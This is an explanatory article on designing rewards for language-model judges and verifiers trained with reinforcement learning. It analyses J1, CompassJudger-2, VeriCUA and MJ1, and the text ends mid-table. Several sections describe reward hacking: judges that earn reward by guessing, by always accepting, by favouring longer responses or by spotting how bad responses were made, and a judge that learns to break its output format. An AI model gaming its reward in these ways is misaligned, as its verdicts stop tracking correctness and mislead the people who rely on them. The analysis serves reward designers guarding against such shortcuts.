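# Reward design for verifier models trained with reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards

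## Verifier models and how reinforcement learning trains them

A verifier model is a language model that assesses the output of another model. It might label a proposed solution to a mathematics problem "correct" or "incorrect", or pick the better of two replies to the same request. It usually writes some reasoning, called the rationale, before giving its final judgement, called the verdict.

Researchers often train verifier models with reinforcement learning. The model produces many outputs, each output receives a numerical reward, and training makes outputs with high rewards more likely. The designer has to decide what to reward, since the verifier learns to do whatever increases its reward.

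The simplest use of a verifier is best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N solutions to a problem and the verifier picks one. A verifier can also supply the reward for training another model. Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026), in *Aletheia*, treat these as the two most common uses of code verifiers, which read a program to estimate whether it would work, so developers don't have to run it. Verifiers also guide revision. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes a research agent built on Google's Gemini Deep Think model that generates a solution, verifies it, corrects it and repeats the process.

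The harm a verifier's mistake does depends on how the verifier is used. Picking the wrong solution out of sixteen spoils one answer, whereas rewarding wrong solutions during training teaches the model to produce them. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, found the worst outcomes where the model in training could learn to trigger the verifier's mistake.

### Judges and critics

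Suppose the question is "What is 15% of 80?" Response A reads "12, because 10% is 8 and 5% is 4." Response B reads "15."

A pointwise judge receives the question and only one response, here response B, and returns a score, perhaps 1 on the 0-to-9 whole-number scale used in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026). A pairwise judge receives both responses and returns "A". A critic receives response B and also writes feedback for whoever has to revise it: "You repeated the percentage. Find 10% of 80, halve it, and add the two numbers."

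*LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong et al., 2024), a survey of the field, treats the evaluation result, the explanation and the feedback as distinct outputs. A single model can produce all three. For example, the prompt in *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instructs a judge to compare a model's answer with a high-quality reference, then write a critique for a second model that sees only the answer.

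Li and colleagues warn against inferring pairwise verdicts from pointwise scores by taking the higher-scored response. A judge may give one response 5 and another 4, yet still choose the second when comparing them directly. It may also choose the first response over the second and the second over the third, but not the first over the third. Pairwise judges are prone to position bias, a tendency to change the verdict when the two responses swap places.

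### Where the labels come from

Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses a rule to compute the reward. In *Tulu 3* (2024), which introduced the name, a program checks each output and returns a fixed reward if the output is verifiably correct and zero otherwise. Training a verifier this way requires items with known correct verdicts. For a pairwise judge, each item consists of a prompt, two responses and a label giving the correct verdict, A or B. The reward is 1 if the judge's verdict matches the label and 0 otherwise. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes training on this binary correctness reward as the dominant approach for judges.

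A verdict is easy to compare with a label, since both are a letter or a number, but some labels are wrong. They mark either an incorrect response as correct (a false accept) or a correct response as incorrect (a false reject). Which error is more common depends on how the researchers obtained the labels.

**Known final answers.** Researchers take problems with an answer key, let a model write solutions, and have a program compare each final answer with the key. These programs mostly err by rejecting correct answers. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) describes a probability problem with the key 448/15625, where an exact-match rule rejected the equal decimal 0.028672. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) tested four widely used checker configurations on rewritten answers that were mathematically identical to the key. The configurations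 accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of them, and a full stop at the end of an answer was often enough to cause a rejection. One configuration also wrongly accepted 10,001 where the key was 10,000, because its tolerance was proportional to the size of the number. Correct answers are also rejected outside artificial tests. Gupta and Joshi report that 38.5% of the 226,000 rejected responses in the *TinyV* (2025) audit were correct. Rule-based checkers do worse outside mathematics. In *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), three of them recognised only 35% to 58% of the correct answers in a broader set of questions.

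Replacing the rule with a language model does not obviously help. On 500 mathematics problems in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards*, the rule wrongly rejected 52 answers and wrongly accepted none, while a language model in the same role wrongly rejected 81 and wrongly accepted 168.

A matching final answer is also weak evidence that the steps before it are sound. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) catalogues solutions that reach the right answer through unsound reasoning. In one, the model derives x = −5 instead of x = 5, but its final answer is still correct because the problem asks for |x|. Human annotators in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) looked for similar flaws, including missing steps and misread theorems. Labels based on the final answer mark all these solutions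 correct, so a verifier that rightly rejects one for its flawed reasoning loses the reward.

Researchers check code with unit tests, running each program on prepared inputs and recording whether it gives the expected outputs. Venkatkrishna and colleagues built their training set this way. They took competition problems with about 25 tests each and kept only those whose tests accepted more than 90% of the known correct programs and rejected more than 90% of the known incorrect ones. This left 4,903 problems. They then assembled lists of two to five programs in which exactly one passed every test, and the verifier received a reward of 1 for picking it.

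Tests tend to err by accepting wrong programs, because a program can fail on inputs the tests don't include. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the original tests of MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, accepted 15.3% of programs that an extended test suite rejected. On inspection, only about half of those programs were wrong, so the extended suite had faults too. The direction of the error also depends on who writes the tests. In another study they cite, 61.9% of repair tests written by language models were defective and rejected the reference solution.

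**Expert scores.** Proofs and essays have no final answer to compare with an answer key, so developers pay experts to grade them, as the developers of DeepSeekMath-V2 did for proofs. Experts can find flawed steps that checking against an answer key would miss, but they are slow and expensive, and they disagree with each other and make mistakes. PRM800K is a large collection of human labels on individual steps of mathematical solutions, and according to Gupta and Joshi, about 20% of the labels are wrong.

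**Human preference labels** come from annotators who read two responses and choose one. Hong and colleagues distinguish objective tasks such as mathematics, where the deciding criterion is clear and the judge must apply it rigorously, from subjective tasks such as chat, where the verdict depends on which criteria the judge picks and how it weighs them. A preference label records the choice but not the criteria behind it. Annotators often write a sentence or two of reasons, which the binary correctness reward ignores. Hong and colleagues used these reasons by training judges to imitate a copy of the same model that had read them. These judges scored 2 to 9 percentage points higher on the subjective categories than judges trained with the binary reward, which suggests that the label alone omits useful information.

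Developers can also have a language model produce the preference or score, a practice that *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) surveys. The label then depends on which model they choose. In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026), two models from different providers scored the same 800 revised texts with the same rubric. When both strictly preferred one of two texts, they chose the same one 77.9% of the time.

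**Deliberately worsened responses.** Developers can also create pairs of responses in which one is deliberately worse. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) produced the worse response by having a model answer an altered version of the user's request. Labelling these pairs takes almost no work, because whoever made the pair knows which response is meant to be worse, but the label is wrong whenever the alteration doesn't make the response worse. A judge may also learn to recognise traces of the alteration, which will be absent from the responses it evaluates later.

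### One update, step by step

Most training runs in this field use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, or a close variant. GRPO compares several attempts at the same item with one another, so there is no need to train a second model to predict the expected reward.

1. The judge writes a group of independent judgements of one item, for instance eight.
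2. A program compares each verdict with the label and returns a reward.
3. The program subtracts the mean reward of the group from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. The outcome is the group-relative advantage of that judgement.
4. Every token of the judgement receives this same advantage, the rationale as much as the verdict.
5. Training raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers that of tokens with a negative one. A clipping rule limits how far one batch of samples can move the model, and a separate penalty (the KL term) holds it near a reference model.

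If a verifier judges one item eight times and is correct six times, the rewards are six ones and two zeros, with a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.433. Each correct judgement has an advantage of (1 − 0.75)/0.433 = +0.58, and each wrong one has an advantage of (0 − 0.75)/0.433 = −1.73. The rarer outcome has the advantage that is larger in magnitude, and the eight advantages sum to zero. The table gives the same calculation for other splits.

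| Correct judgements out of 8 | Standard deviation | Advantage of a correct judgement | Advantage of a wrong judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.500 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 6 | 0.433 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 7 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | no signal | – |

If all eight judgements agree with the label, or none does, every reward equals the mean and the judge learns nothing from the item. This happens often. A judge that is right 90% of the time on an item gets all eight judgements right in 43% of groups (0.9 to the eighth power). Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, put the share of groups with no learning signal at 44% for groups of eight on a large set of mathematics problems. Hard items are affected too. In one experiment with groups of eight, *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) reports an average of 2.14 useful steps per run for prompts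 classed as unlearnable and 5.26 for easy ones.

Dividing by the standard deviation is contested. It gives lopsided items, such as those split seven to one, more weight than they would otherwise have, but still less than evenly split ones. Bay and Yearick prove that with rewards of 1 and 0, the size of the whole update for an item is proportional to the standard deviation, other things being equal. By their formula, a seven-to-one item moves the model about two thirds as much as an evenly split one, or 44% as much under Dr. GRPO, a variant that leaves out the division. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to this kind of training, the division gives the most weight to items that are almost decided. That is true of the single odd judgement in a seven-to-one split, which has an advantage of −2.65, but not of the item as a whole.

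GRPO also averages over the tokens within each judgement, which weakens the penalty on each token of a long wrong judgement, and the guide is right to criticize this. Each token in a wrong judgement of 400 tokens gets a quarter of the penalty it would get in a wrong judgement of 100 tokens. Dr. GRPO removes this averaging too.

By the same arithmetic, if the label in the example is wrong, the two mistaken judgements match it and receive +1.73 each, while the six correct ones receive −0.58 each.

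### Shifting and scaling the rewards

Suppose a designer multiplies every reward in a group by a positive constant a and adds a constant b. The mean m becomes am + b. The standard deviation s becomes as, because adding a constant does not change the spread. The new advantage of a judgement with reward r is

(ar + b − am − b) / (as) = (r − m) / s,

which is the old one. Paying 10 points for a correct verdict instead of 1 has no effect. Nor does charging a point for a wrong verdict: with rewards of 1 and −1 the mean in the example is 0.5, the standard deviation is 0.866, and the advantages are again +0.58 and −1.73. Since the KL term stands outside the reward in GRPO, the rest of the update stays the same too.

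With only two reward values, then, the reward affects training only through which judgements get the higher value. To change the training, a designer has to change which judgements get it or add a third value. Venkatkrishna and colleagues added a third value, −1, for output in the wrong format. If one of the two failed judgements in the example is in the wrong format, its advantage becomes −2.33, and the advantage of the other, which is merely wrong, shrinks to −0.90.

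The rule holds only if the constants are the same for every judgement in the group; a bonus for only some judgements changes the advantages. Programs usually add a tiny number to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, so the invariance to scaling is very slightly inexact. Dr. GRPO does not divide by the standard deviation, so multiplying the rewards does change the size of the update, although adding a constant still cancels out.

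### Reward families and reward hacking

A verifier receives the binary correctness reward when its verdict matches the label. A consistency reward depends on whether its judgements of the same material agree, for instance when the two responses being compared are swapped. A score-improvement reward for a critic depends on how much a response's score rises after it is revised using the critic's feedback. Some designs add reward terms for sound reasons or well-calibrated confidence.

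Each of these stands in for something harder to measure. A model can therefore raise the reward without improving what it stands for, or while making it worse, which is called reward hacking. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) studies the case where a checker accepts some wrong responses. Suppose it accepts 60% of a model's responses and a tenth of those are wrong, so that 54% of all responses are correct. After more training it accepts 70%, but three tenths of those are wrong. The reward has risen from 0.60 to 0.70, while correctness has fallen to 49%. Moya and colleagues also prove that nobody can detect this from the training record alone, because the prompts, responses and rewards look the same whether or not the accepted responses are correct, so detecting it requires correctness labels from another source.

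A verifier model can be fooled by another model trained against it, and it can exploit its own reward rule while it is being trained. Every reward design should therefore be checked for easy behaviours that would also earn the reward. Several such behaviours can earn a reward for correct verdicts. A pairwise judge that guesses earns half the points on average, which is one reason Venkatkrishna and colleagues used lists of up to five programs, where guessing succeeds 32% of the time. If four fifths of the solutions in a training set are wrong, a judge that rejects everything earns 0.8 on average. If the better response is usually the longer one, a judge can earn most of the reward by comparing word counts.

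## J1: one point for a correct verdict

J1 is a family of judges that Whitehouse and colleagues at Meta trained with the binary correctness reward and presented at ICLR 2026. The main version is a pairwise judge that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. The variants include a pointwise judge and a judge that earns the point only if it picks the better response in both orders.

### The training pairs

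Whitehouse and colleagues trained J1 on 22,000 synthetic pairs, without human labels. The requests in 17,000 pairs come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Those in the other 5,000 come from MATH, a set of mathematics problems with known answers.

For the WildChat pairs, a model writes an altered version of each request and answers the altered version. If the user asked for a vegetarian dinner for four, the altered request might be for a vegetarian lunch for two. The resulting answer is the worse response to the original request, even if it answers the altered one well. For a MATH problem, the worse response is a model's attempt that ends in the wrong answer, so these labels depend on an answer key.

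Every pair appears in both orders within the same training batch, so A is the right verdict exactly as often as B, and a judge that always answers A earns half the points. The judge writes five judgements of each item.

### Results

The natural comparison for J1 is EvalPlanner, an earlier judge that several of the same researchers trained on the same data with direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO takes pairs of judgements collected beforehand and makes the preferred one in each pair more likely. J1 instead writes new judgements throughout training, so the reward always applies to the current model's mistakes.

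The figures in the table are percentages from the October 2025 version of the paper. PPE Correctness consists of 12,700 pairs of model responses to questions with checkable answers, in mathematics, science, general knowledge, coding and instruction following. The last column is the average over five benchmarks, including PPE. Model sizes such as 8B are in billions of parameters.

| Starting model | Judge | PPE Correctness | Average of five benchmarks |
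|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | untrained | 54.7 | 48.3 |
| Llama 8B | EvalPlanner | 52.8 | 56.2 |
| Llama 8B | J1 | 59.2 | 61.9 |
| Llama 70B | untrained | 65.7 | 64.3 |
| Llama 70B | EvalPlanner | 70.2 | 73.2 |
| Llama 70B | J1 | 72.9 | 75.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | untrained | 66.5 | 77.3 |
| Qwen3 32B | J1, trained on pairwise and pointwise judging | 76.8 | 80.8 |

J1 improves on its starting model at every size. Only part of that gain comes from reasoning at length before answering. A Llama 8B model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning averages 54.7 on the five benchmarks, about halfway between the starting model and J1.

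J1's advantage over EvalPlanner is smaller than the paper suggests. Whitehouse and colleagues report a lead of more than six points on PPE Correctness, but that is for their Qwen judge against a Llama one. When both start from the same 70B model, J1 leads by 2.7 points, and EvalPlanner had already gained 4.5 over that model. On RewardBench, a widely used set of about 3,000 pairs, EvalPlanner 70B is slightly ahead (93.8 to 93.3), even though the researchers used RewardBench to choose which J1 model to keep. J1's advantage is clearer at 8B, where it gained 4.5 points on PPE Correctness while EvalPlanner scored below its starting model.

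The gains are also uneven across subjects. J1 70B gained 12.9 points on the mathematics pairs and 6.4 on the coding pairs, although its training data did not include a set of coding problems. J1 8B gained 7.1 points in mathematics but reached only 53.1% on coding and 53.2% on graduate-level science questions, where random guessing would score 50%.

The second half of PPE contains 10,200 human preferences between chat responses. The October version averages the two halves for most models, so the preference scores must be calculated by subtraction. This gives about 65.9 for the untrained 70B model and 66.3 for J1 70B. Training barely improved the 70B model's agreement with human preferences about chat, even though more than three quarters of the training pairs were chat requests. The 8B judge improved more, from about 56.5 to 60.3.

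### Adding a penalty for wrong verdicts

An earlier version of the paper, written before the researchers added the Qwen judges, compares three rewards for the 8B model. One rewards only correct verdicts. A second adds a negative reward for wrong verdicts, and a third adds a reward for the right output format.

| Test set | Number of pairs | Correct verdicts only | With penalty | With format reward |
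|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE Preference | 10,200 | 60.3 | 60.0 | 60.2 |
| PPE Correctness | 12,700 | 59.2 | 59.1 | 58.3 |
| RewardBench | 3,000 | 85.7 | 85.4 | 85.6 |
| RM-Bench | 4,000 | 73.4 | 70.8 | 71.8 |
| JudgeBench | 350 | 42.0 | 44.9 | 40.3 |
| FollowBenchEval | 205 | 48.3 | 42.0 | 49.3 |

Whitehouse and colleagues conclude that the additions make the judge slightly worse. That result is strange for the penalty, because a one-point penalty only shifts and rescales the rewards, which has no effect under GRPO.

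The penalty for wrong verdicts could matter if some outputs contain no readable verdict. The training settings in the paper's appendix give neither the size of the penalty nor the reward for such outputs. If these outputs earn 0 in both designs, they get the same reward as a wrong verdict when there is no penalty, and a reward halfway between wrong and correct when the penalty is one point.

On a hard item, four of the five judgements might be wrong and the fifth might have no readable verdict. Without the penalty, all five get 0 and the judge learns nothing. With the penalty, the rewards are four −1s and a 0, so the unreadable output has an advantage of +2.0 and the wrong verdicts −0.5 each. The judge would learn to break the format on items it tends to get wrong. If unreadable outputs also get −1, there are only two reward levels again and the penalty changes nothing.

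The other possibility is chance. The penalty appears to help by 2.9 points on JudgeBench, which is ten pairs out of 350, and to hurt by 6.3 points on FollowBenchEval, which is 13 pairs out of 205. If the two judges' errors were independent, the standard error of the difference would be 3.7 points on JudgeBench and 4.9 on FollowBenchEval, so neither difference would be statistically significant. But the judges were trained from the same model and probably agree on many pairs, and the more they agree, the smaller the true standard error. The FollowBenchEval difference would be significant at the 5% level if one judge was right and the other wrong on fewer than about 45 of the 205 pairs.

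The 2.6-point drop on RM-Bench is harder to explain this way, because the benchmark has 4,000 pairs and the drop is more than twice the standard error. But training also adds noise. Two runs with the same model and reward produce different judges, because the sampled judgements differ. The earlier version of the paper reports seven alternatives to the standard 8B judge, which change the reward, prompt, output or training settings. All seven score lower on RM-Bench, by 1.1 to 3.6 points. It seems more likely that the standard run happened to do well on RM-Bench than that seven unrelated changes all do harm.

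If the penalty was a rescaling, the first two columns of the table report two runs of the same experiment. The differences between them give a rough estimate of how much results vary by chance, which is about 3 points on JudgeBench and RM-Bench, 6 on FollowBenchEval, and a few tenths on the others. J1 70B's leads over EvalPlanner on JudgeBench (3.4 points) and FollowBenchEval (3.9) would then be weak evidence that J1's training is better. Its 2.7-point lead on PPE Correctness is much stronger evidence because that test set is large.

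### Other ways to earn the point

A judge can earn the point without assessing the responses.

Lucky guesses affect training as well as the final score. If a judge guesses on an item five times, all five verdicts agree only 6% of the time, so 94% of groups produce nonzero advantages. These advantages are noise, and they reinforce whatever reasoning preceded the lucky guesses. The noise averages out over many items, but it slows learning on the pairs the judge finds hardest. A correct verdict reached through bad reasoning, rather than a guess, also receives the same reward.

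A pointwise judge can earn more reward by always giving the more common verdict than by judging each response with some skill. If 70% of the responses in the training set are correct, always answering "correct" earns 0.7 points on average, while a judge that is right 65% of the time on both correct and incorrect responses earns 0.65.

When most responses are correct, training moves an undecided judge towards always answering "correct". Suppose the judge can't distinguish the responses and outputs "correct" with the same probability for all of them. Each correct response raises that probability, and each incorrect response lowers it by the same amount. With a 70/30 split, the probability rises overall. Once the judge always outputs "correct", its advantages are all zero and the reward no longer changes its behaviour.

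Under standard GRPO, giving a larger reward for correct verdicts on the rarer kind of response doesn't help. All the judgements in a group concern the same response, so the change scales their rewards equally and cancels out when the advantages are computed. The designer has to balance the data instead, or weight the items after computing the advantages. J1 balances its pairs by showing each one in both orders. On JudgeBench, the 8B model was right 67.4% of the time with the responses in one order and 42.3% in the other before training, and 63.1% and 51.4% after, so balanced data reduced the preference for one position without removing it.

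**Recognising how the bad response was made.** In J1's chat pairs, the worse response answers a different request. A judge can therefore identify it by checking which response matches the request, without considering whether either is accurate, clear or useful. If a judge did this perfectly on the 17,000 chat pairs and guessed on the 5,000 mathematics pairs, it would earn 0.89 points per pair on average. J1's prompt tells the judge to write evaluation criteria and ignore length, but the reward does not enforce either instruction.

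Some evidence suggests that J1 learned more than this. It improved on PPE, whose pairs come from ordinary model responses, not from altered requests. On RewardBench, training raised the 8B judge's score on hard chat pairs from 46.1%, which is below chance, to 80.3%, while its score on ordinary chat pairs hardly changed (92.7% to 92.9%). These category scores are from the earlier version of the paper. However, agreement with human preferences rose very little at 70B, as one would expect if the chat pairs mostly taught the judge to check relevance, which a 70B model can already do.

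The mathematics pairs avoid this weakness because the worse response is a real attempt at the same problem. To find the mistake, the judge has to solve the problem or follow the steps. J1 70B's largest gain on PPE Correctness was in mathematics. This is weak evidence for using natural errors, since the training data came from the same subject and human preferences are noisier labels than an answer key.

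Developers can test for leftover traces by hiding the request and showing the judge only the two responses. Without the request, the answer to an altered request should look as good as the answer to the original. If the judge still picks the intended winner well over half the time, the responses contain clues to which one is meant to win. Developers need to replace pairs that fail this test with pairs in which both responses come from the same model and prompt.

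### CompassJudger-2: rewarding the verdict token

GRPO gives every token in the judgement the same advantage, including the reasoning. *CompassJudger-2* (Zhang, Cao et al., 2025) uses the same 1-or-0 reward but applies it only to the single token that states the verdict.

A 72-billion-parameter model writes several judgements of each item, and the researchers discard those with the wrong verdict. The judge in training then learns to imitate the remaining ones. At the verdict token it has an extra loss, the margin loss:

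max(0, γ − log p(correct verdict) + log p(wrong verdict))

Here p is the probability that the judge assigns to each verdict after reading the reasoning. Training raises the log-probability of the correct verdict relative to that of the wrong one until the difference is at least γ, at which point the loss is zero.

Zhang and colleagues derive this approach from the policy gradient, arguing that the other tokens drop out of the gradient because the reward depends only on the verdict token. This holds for tokens after the verdict but not for those before it, since the reasoning affects which verdict follows. In practice the imitation step compensates for much of this omission, because it raises the probability of reasoning that led to correct verdicts. But the judge never learns from its own failed reasoning, whereas J1 does when a wrong verdict gives the preceding tokens a negative advantage.

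The 7B judge averages 72.1% on four benchmarks, compared with 57.3% for the model it started from. The 32B judge averages 73.3%, up from 70.9%. The smaller judge had more to gain from imitating a 72B model, so these results do not show how much the verdict reward contributed.

### VeriCUA: a reward that depends on checking

J1's judge is given all the evidence it needs, but a judge of agents that operate a computer often isn't. If an agent's task was to save a document, the last screenshot may show the document without showing whether the file on disk changed. *VeriCUA* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trains a judge that can request more evidence before it decides.

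The judge reads the task, the agent's actions and the latest screenshots. It writes a short list of conditions for success and marks each as satisfied, violated or unresolved. The verdict is failure if any condition is violated and success if all are satisfied. Otherwise, the judge sends the unresolved conditions to a second model, the probe, which clicks through the live computer environment and returns evidence. The judge can call the probe at most twice. Only the judge is trained. The label comes from a program that checks the agent's result before the probe interacts with the environment.

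The judge's request makes a large difference to the probe's search. In one case, the task was to disable a feature called Presenter Console, but the screenshots never showed the relevant setting. When an untrained judge named only the condition to check, the probe took nine steps and didn't find the setting. The trained judge also named the menu, and the probe found the setting in two steps.

A reward for correctness alone would be the same for a correct verdict with or without probing. In GRPO, the judge might still learn when a probe is worth making by comparing several attempts at the same item. Wang and colleagues can't make this comparison, because a probe changes the environment and running the agent again may not reproduce the same final state. They have one attempt for each final state, so they include the value of probing in the reward.

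| Verdict | Without probing | After probing |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +1.0 | +0.7 |
| Wrong | −0.7 | −0.3 |
| Undecided or unreadable | −1.0 | −1.0 |

J1 also replaces GRPO's within-group normalization with normalization across the batch, subtracting the batch mean from each reward and dividing by the batch standard deviation. Because tasks now share a mean, the effect of giving larger rewards for some tasks than for others would no longer cancel out.

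Whether this schedule rewards needless probing depends on p, the chance that the verdict from screenshots alone is correct, and q, the chance that it is correct after probing. If the judge always reaches a verdict, the expected reward is 1.7p − 0.7 without a probe and q − 0.3 with one. Probing therefore has the higher expected reward when q is greater than 1.7p − 0.4.

| Accuracy from screenshots alone | Accuracy needed after probing for it to pay |
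|---|---|
| 50% | above 45% |
| 60% | above 62% |
| 70% | above 79% |
| 80% | above 96% |
| 90% | never pays |

The reward therefore encourages needless probing, but only when the judge is close to guessing. Below 57% accuracy, a probe that finds nothing still raises the expected reward, because it reduces the penalty for a wrong verdict. At 50% accuracy, such a probe raises the expected reward from 0.15 to 0.20. This advantage disappears if probing leaves the judge undecided even about 4% of the time, since the penalty for being undecided is a full point. Once the judge has probed, a second round carries no further penalty.

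The schedule more often discourages useful probing. A judge that is 85% sure earns more by answering at once, even if a probe would settle the verdict with certainty. Probing earns more only when the judge's confidence is below a threshold, which is at most 82% and depends on how much the probe would help. This differs from Wang and colleagues' claim that the reward favours probing exactly when the screenshot verdict is likely to be wrong. Discouraging probes may be a sensible trade-off for speed, but it means accepting some errors that the judge could have avoided.

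Undecided outputs earn less than wrong verdicts, the opposite of the problem a penalty could have caused in J1. The judge should therefore always commit to an answer once its probes run out, even if it has to guess.

The trained 4B judge agreed with the program's result on 82.0% of judgements in OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, compared with 73.7% for the same model without training. Most of the gain came from imitating about 1,270 successful judgements by a larger model, Kimi K2.6, which raised agreement to 79.4%. Reinforcement learning then added 2.6 points, equivalent to about 11 of the 414 test cases. The trained judge also beat the untrained model by 4.0 points on phone tasks and 1.3 points on web tasks, none of which it had trained on. GPT-5.4, with two examples in its prompt, reached 81.4% on OSWorld, but its probes used more than twice as many tokens.

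Wang and colleagues then used the judge to train an agent. During that training, the judge asked for a probe in 4.3% of its decisions, compared with 5.7% for the untrained judge, so there is no sign of excessive probing. Undecided verdicts fell from 1.9% to 0.4%, as expected from the reward schedule. The ablations vary the training stage, the number of probing rounds and the size of the probe but do not isolate the probing term, so the drop in probing could come from the reward schedule or from the imitation stage.

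The judge agreed with the program 81.4% of the time during the agent's training, up from 77.8%. It wrongly rejected 4.6% of successes, down from 10.0%. Wrong rejections and undecided verdicts can account for at most 5 of the remaining 18.6 points, so most of its errors were false accepts, in which the agent received a reward for a task it had failed. The agent still improved, solving 132 of 280 tasks at least once in four attempts, compared with 123 before training and 128 when trained with the untrained judge. The four-task difference between the two trained agents is too small to establish that the better judge produced the better agent.

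## J1 and MJ1: rewarding verdicts that stay the same

Balanced data did not eliminate J1's position bias, so Whitehouse and colleagues also tried a consistency reward. MJ1, a later judge of images, earns one reward for a correct verdict and another if it still prefers the same response after the two responses swap places. Other researchers reward agreement alone, without labels.

### Measuring position bias

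Accuracy can hide position bias. On PPE Correctness, the untrained Llama 8B judge was right 54.7% of the time in one order and 54.1% in the other, but swapping the responses changed its verdict on 44.1% of the pairs. If the better response comes first about half the time, a judge that favors the first response gains about as many correct verdicts as it loses.

Whitehouse and colleagues use two better measures. The flip rate is the share of pairs on which the verdict changes when the order of the responses is swapped. Position-consistent accuracy is the share of pairs that the judge gets right in both orders. A judge that always picks the first response has a flip rate of 100% and a position-consistent accuracy of 0%. A judge that picks at random averages 50% and 25%.

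The flip rate includes both flips caused by a steady preference for one position and flips caused by verdicts so uncertain that any change to the prompt can change them. Developers can tell these faults apart by counting how often the judge picks the response in first position both times and how often it picks the response in second position both times. A steady preference makes one count much larger than the other.

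JudgeBench and FollowBenchEval use position-consistent accuracy, so a judge's score can rise a lot even if its verdicts are hardly more accurate. J1 8B scored 42.0 on JudgeBench, 9.7 points more than the model it started from, but its accuracy averaged over the two response orders rose by only 2.4 points. Calculating from the published accuracies, the other 7.3 points came from changing its verdict less often when the order was swapped.

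### A point only for both orders

The consistency reward is 1 if the judge gives the correct verdict in both orders and 0 otherwise. The table compares what three simple judges earn per judgement under this reward and under the plain reward for a correct verdict. In the last row, f is the share of pairs in which the longer response is better.

| Judge | Plain reward | Both-orders reward |
|---|---|---|
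| Always picks the first response | 0.5 | 0 |
| Flips a coin | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Always picks the longer response | f | f |

Under the plain reward, a judge with no skill earns the same whether or not it prefers a position, so training doesn't discourage the preference. The both-orders reward discourages it, because guessing at random earns more than always picking the first response.

A judge with no skill can do better still by following a fixed rule about the content, such as picking whichever response comes first alphabetically. This rule is right on half the pairs and gives the same verdict in both orders, so it earns 0.5, twice as much as the coin. The both-orders reward therefore favours stable verdicts even when the judge cannot tell which response is better.

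Rewarding a judge only when it is right in both orders can favor a shortcut over real skill. Suppose a judge is right 80% of the time, with independent errors in the two orders, and the longer response is better in 70% of pairs. Under the plain reward, the judge averages 0.8 and a rule that always picks the longer response averages 0.7. Under the both-orders reward, the judge's average drops to 0.64, while the rule's stays at 0.7 because it picks the same response in either order.

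Swapping the order of the responses cannot expose a preference for length, so developers need training pairs in which the better response lacks the feature the judge tends to favor. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) trained a 7B judge with GRPO on data that included examples built to counter known biases. Leaving out those examples roughly doubled the measured bias rate.

### Matching judgements across the two orders

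The reward needs a rule for matching the five judgements from one order with the five from the other within a batch. The paper does not give one, and the choice of rule matters a lot under GRPO.

Suppose four of the five verdicts are correct in the first order and two of the five in the second. The simplest rule pairs the first verdict in one order with the first verdict in the other, the second with the second, and so on. At most two of the four correct verdicts in the first order can then earn the point. If two do, each has an advantage of +1.22, while the other two correct verdicts have the same advantage as the wrong one, −0.82. The training signal is therefore noisy, because it sometimes penalizes a correct verdict that was paired with a wrong one.

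Averaging would remove this noise, but it would also turn the consistency reward back into a reward for correctness. Each correct verdict in the first order would earn 0.4, the share of correct verdicts in the second order, and the wrong verdict would earn 0. All the rewards in the first group would then be 0.4 times the plain rewards, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels that factor. The advantages would be +0.5 and −2.0, the same as under the plain reward. The exception is when every verdict in the other order is wrong, because all the rewards are then 0 and the group provides no signal.

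One-to-one matching does discourage position bias. Let p be the judge's accuracy when the better response comes first and q its accuracy when it comes second. If the judge's errors in the two orders are independent, the expected reward is pq. A small increase in the log-odds of the correct verdict raises this reward in proportion to p(1 − p)q when the better response comes first and q(1 − q)p when it comes second.

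For a judge that nearly always picks the first response, with p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, these values are 0.009 and 0.081, so the push towards the correct verdict is nine times stronger in the order the judge usually gets wrong. Under the plain reward both values are 0.09, so the push towards the first response in one order cancels the push towards the second response in the other.

The drawback of one-to-one matching is a sparser reward. If a judge is guessing, five judgements of one order give no learning signal 24% of the time, compared with 6% under the plain reward.

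*J4R* (2025) changes how GRPO forms its groups by treating the two orders as equivalent starting points when it computes group-relative advantages. Its 7B judge, trained from Qwen2.5, raised average benchmark accuracy from 35.9% to 46.0%. The paper also reports more consistent verdicts and compares the method with training on data that balances the two labels.

### What the consistency reward changed

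Whitehouse and colleagues compared the rewards on the 8B judge. Their main results for this judge use the version trained on both orders with the plain reward. Figures in the table are percentages, and the last column is calculated as 100 minus the sum of the two columns before it.

| Test set | Training | Accuracy in each order | Right in both | Flips | Wrong in both (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
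| PPE Correctness | None | 54.7 / 54.1 | 30.2 | 44.1 | 25.7 |
| PPE Correctness | One random order | 58.3 / 57.6 | 38.3 | 36.7 | 25.0 |
| PPE Correctness | Both orders | 59.2 / 58.4 | 39.1 | 36.8 | 24.1 |
| PPE Correctness | Consistency reward | 58.4 / 58.2 | 43.9 | 28.7 | 27.4 |
| JudgeBench | None | 67.4 / 42.3 | 32.3 | 37.4 | 30.3 |
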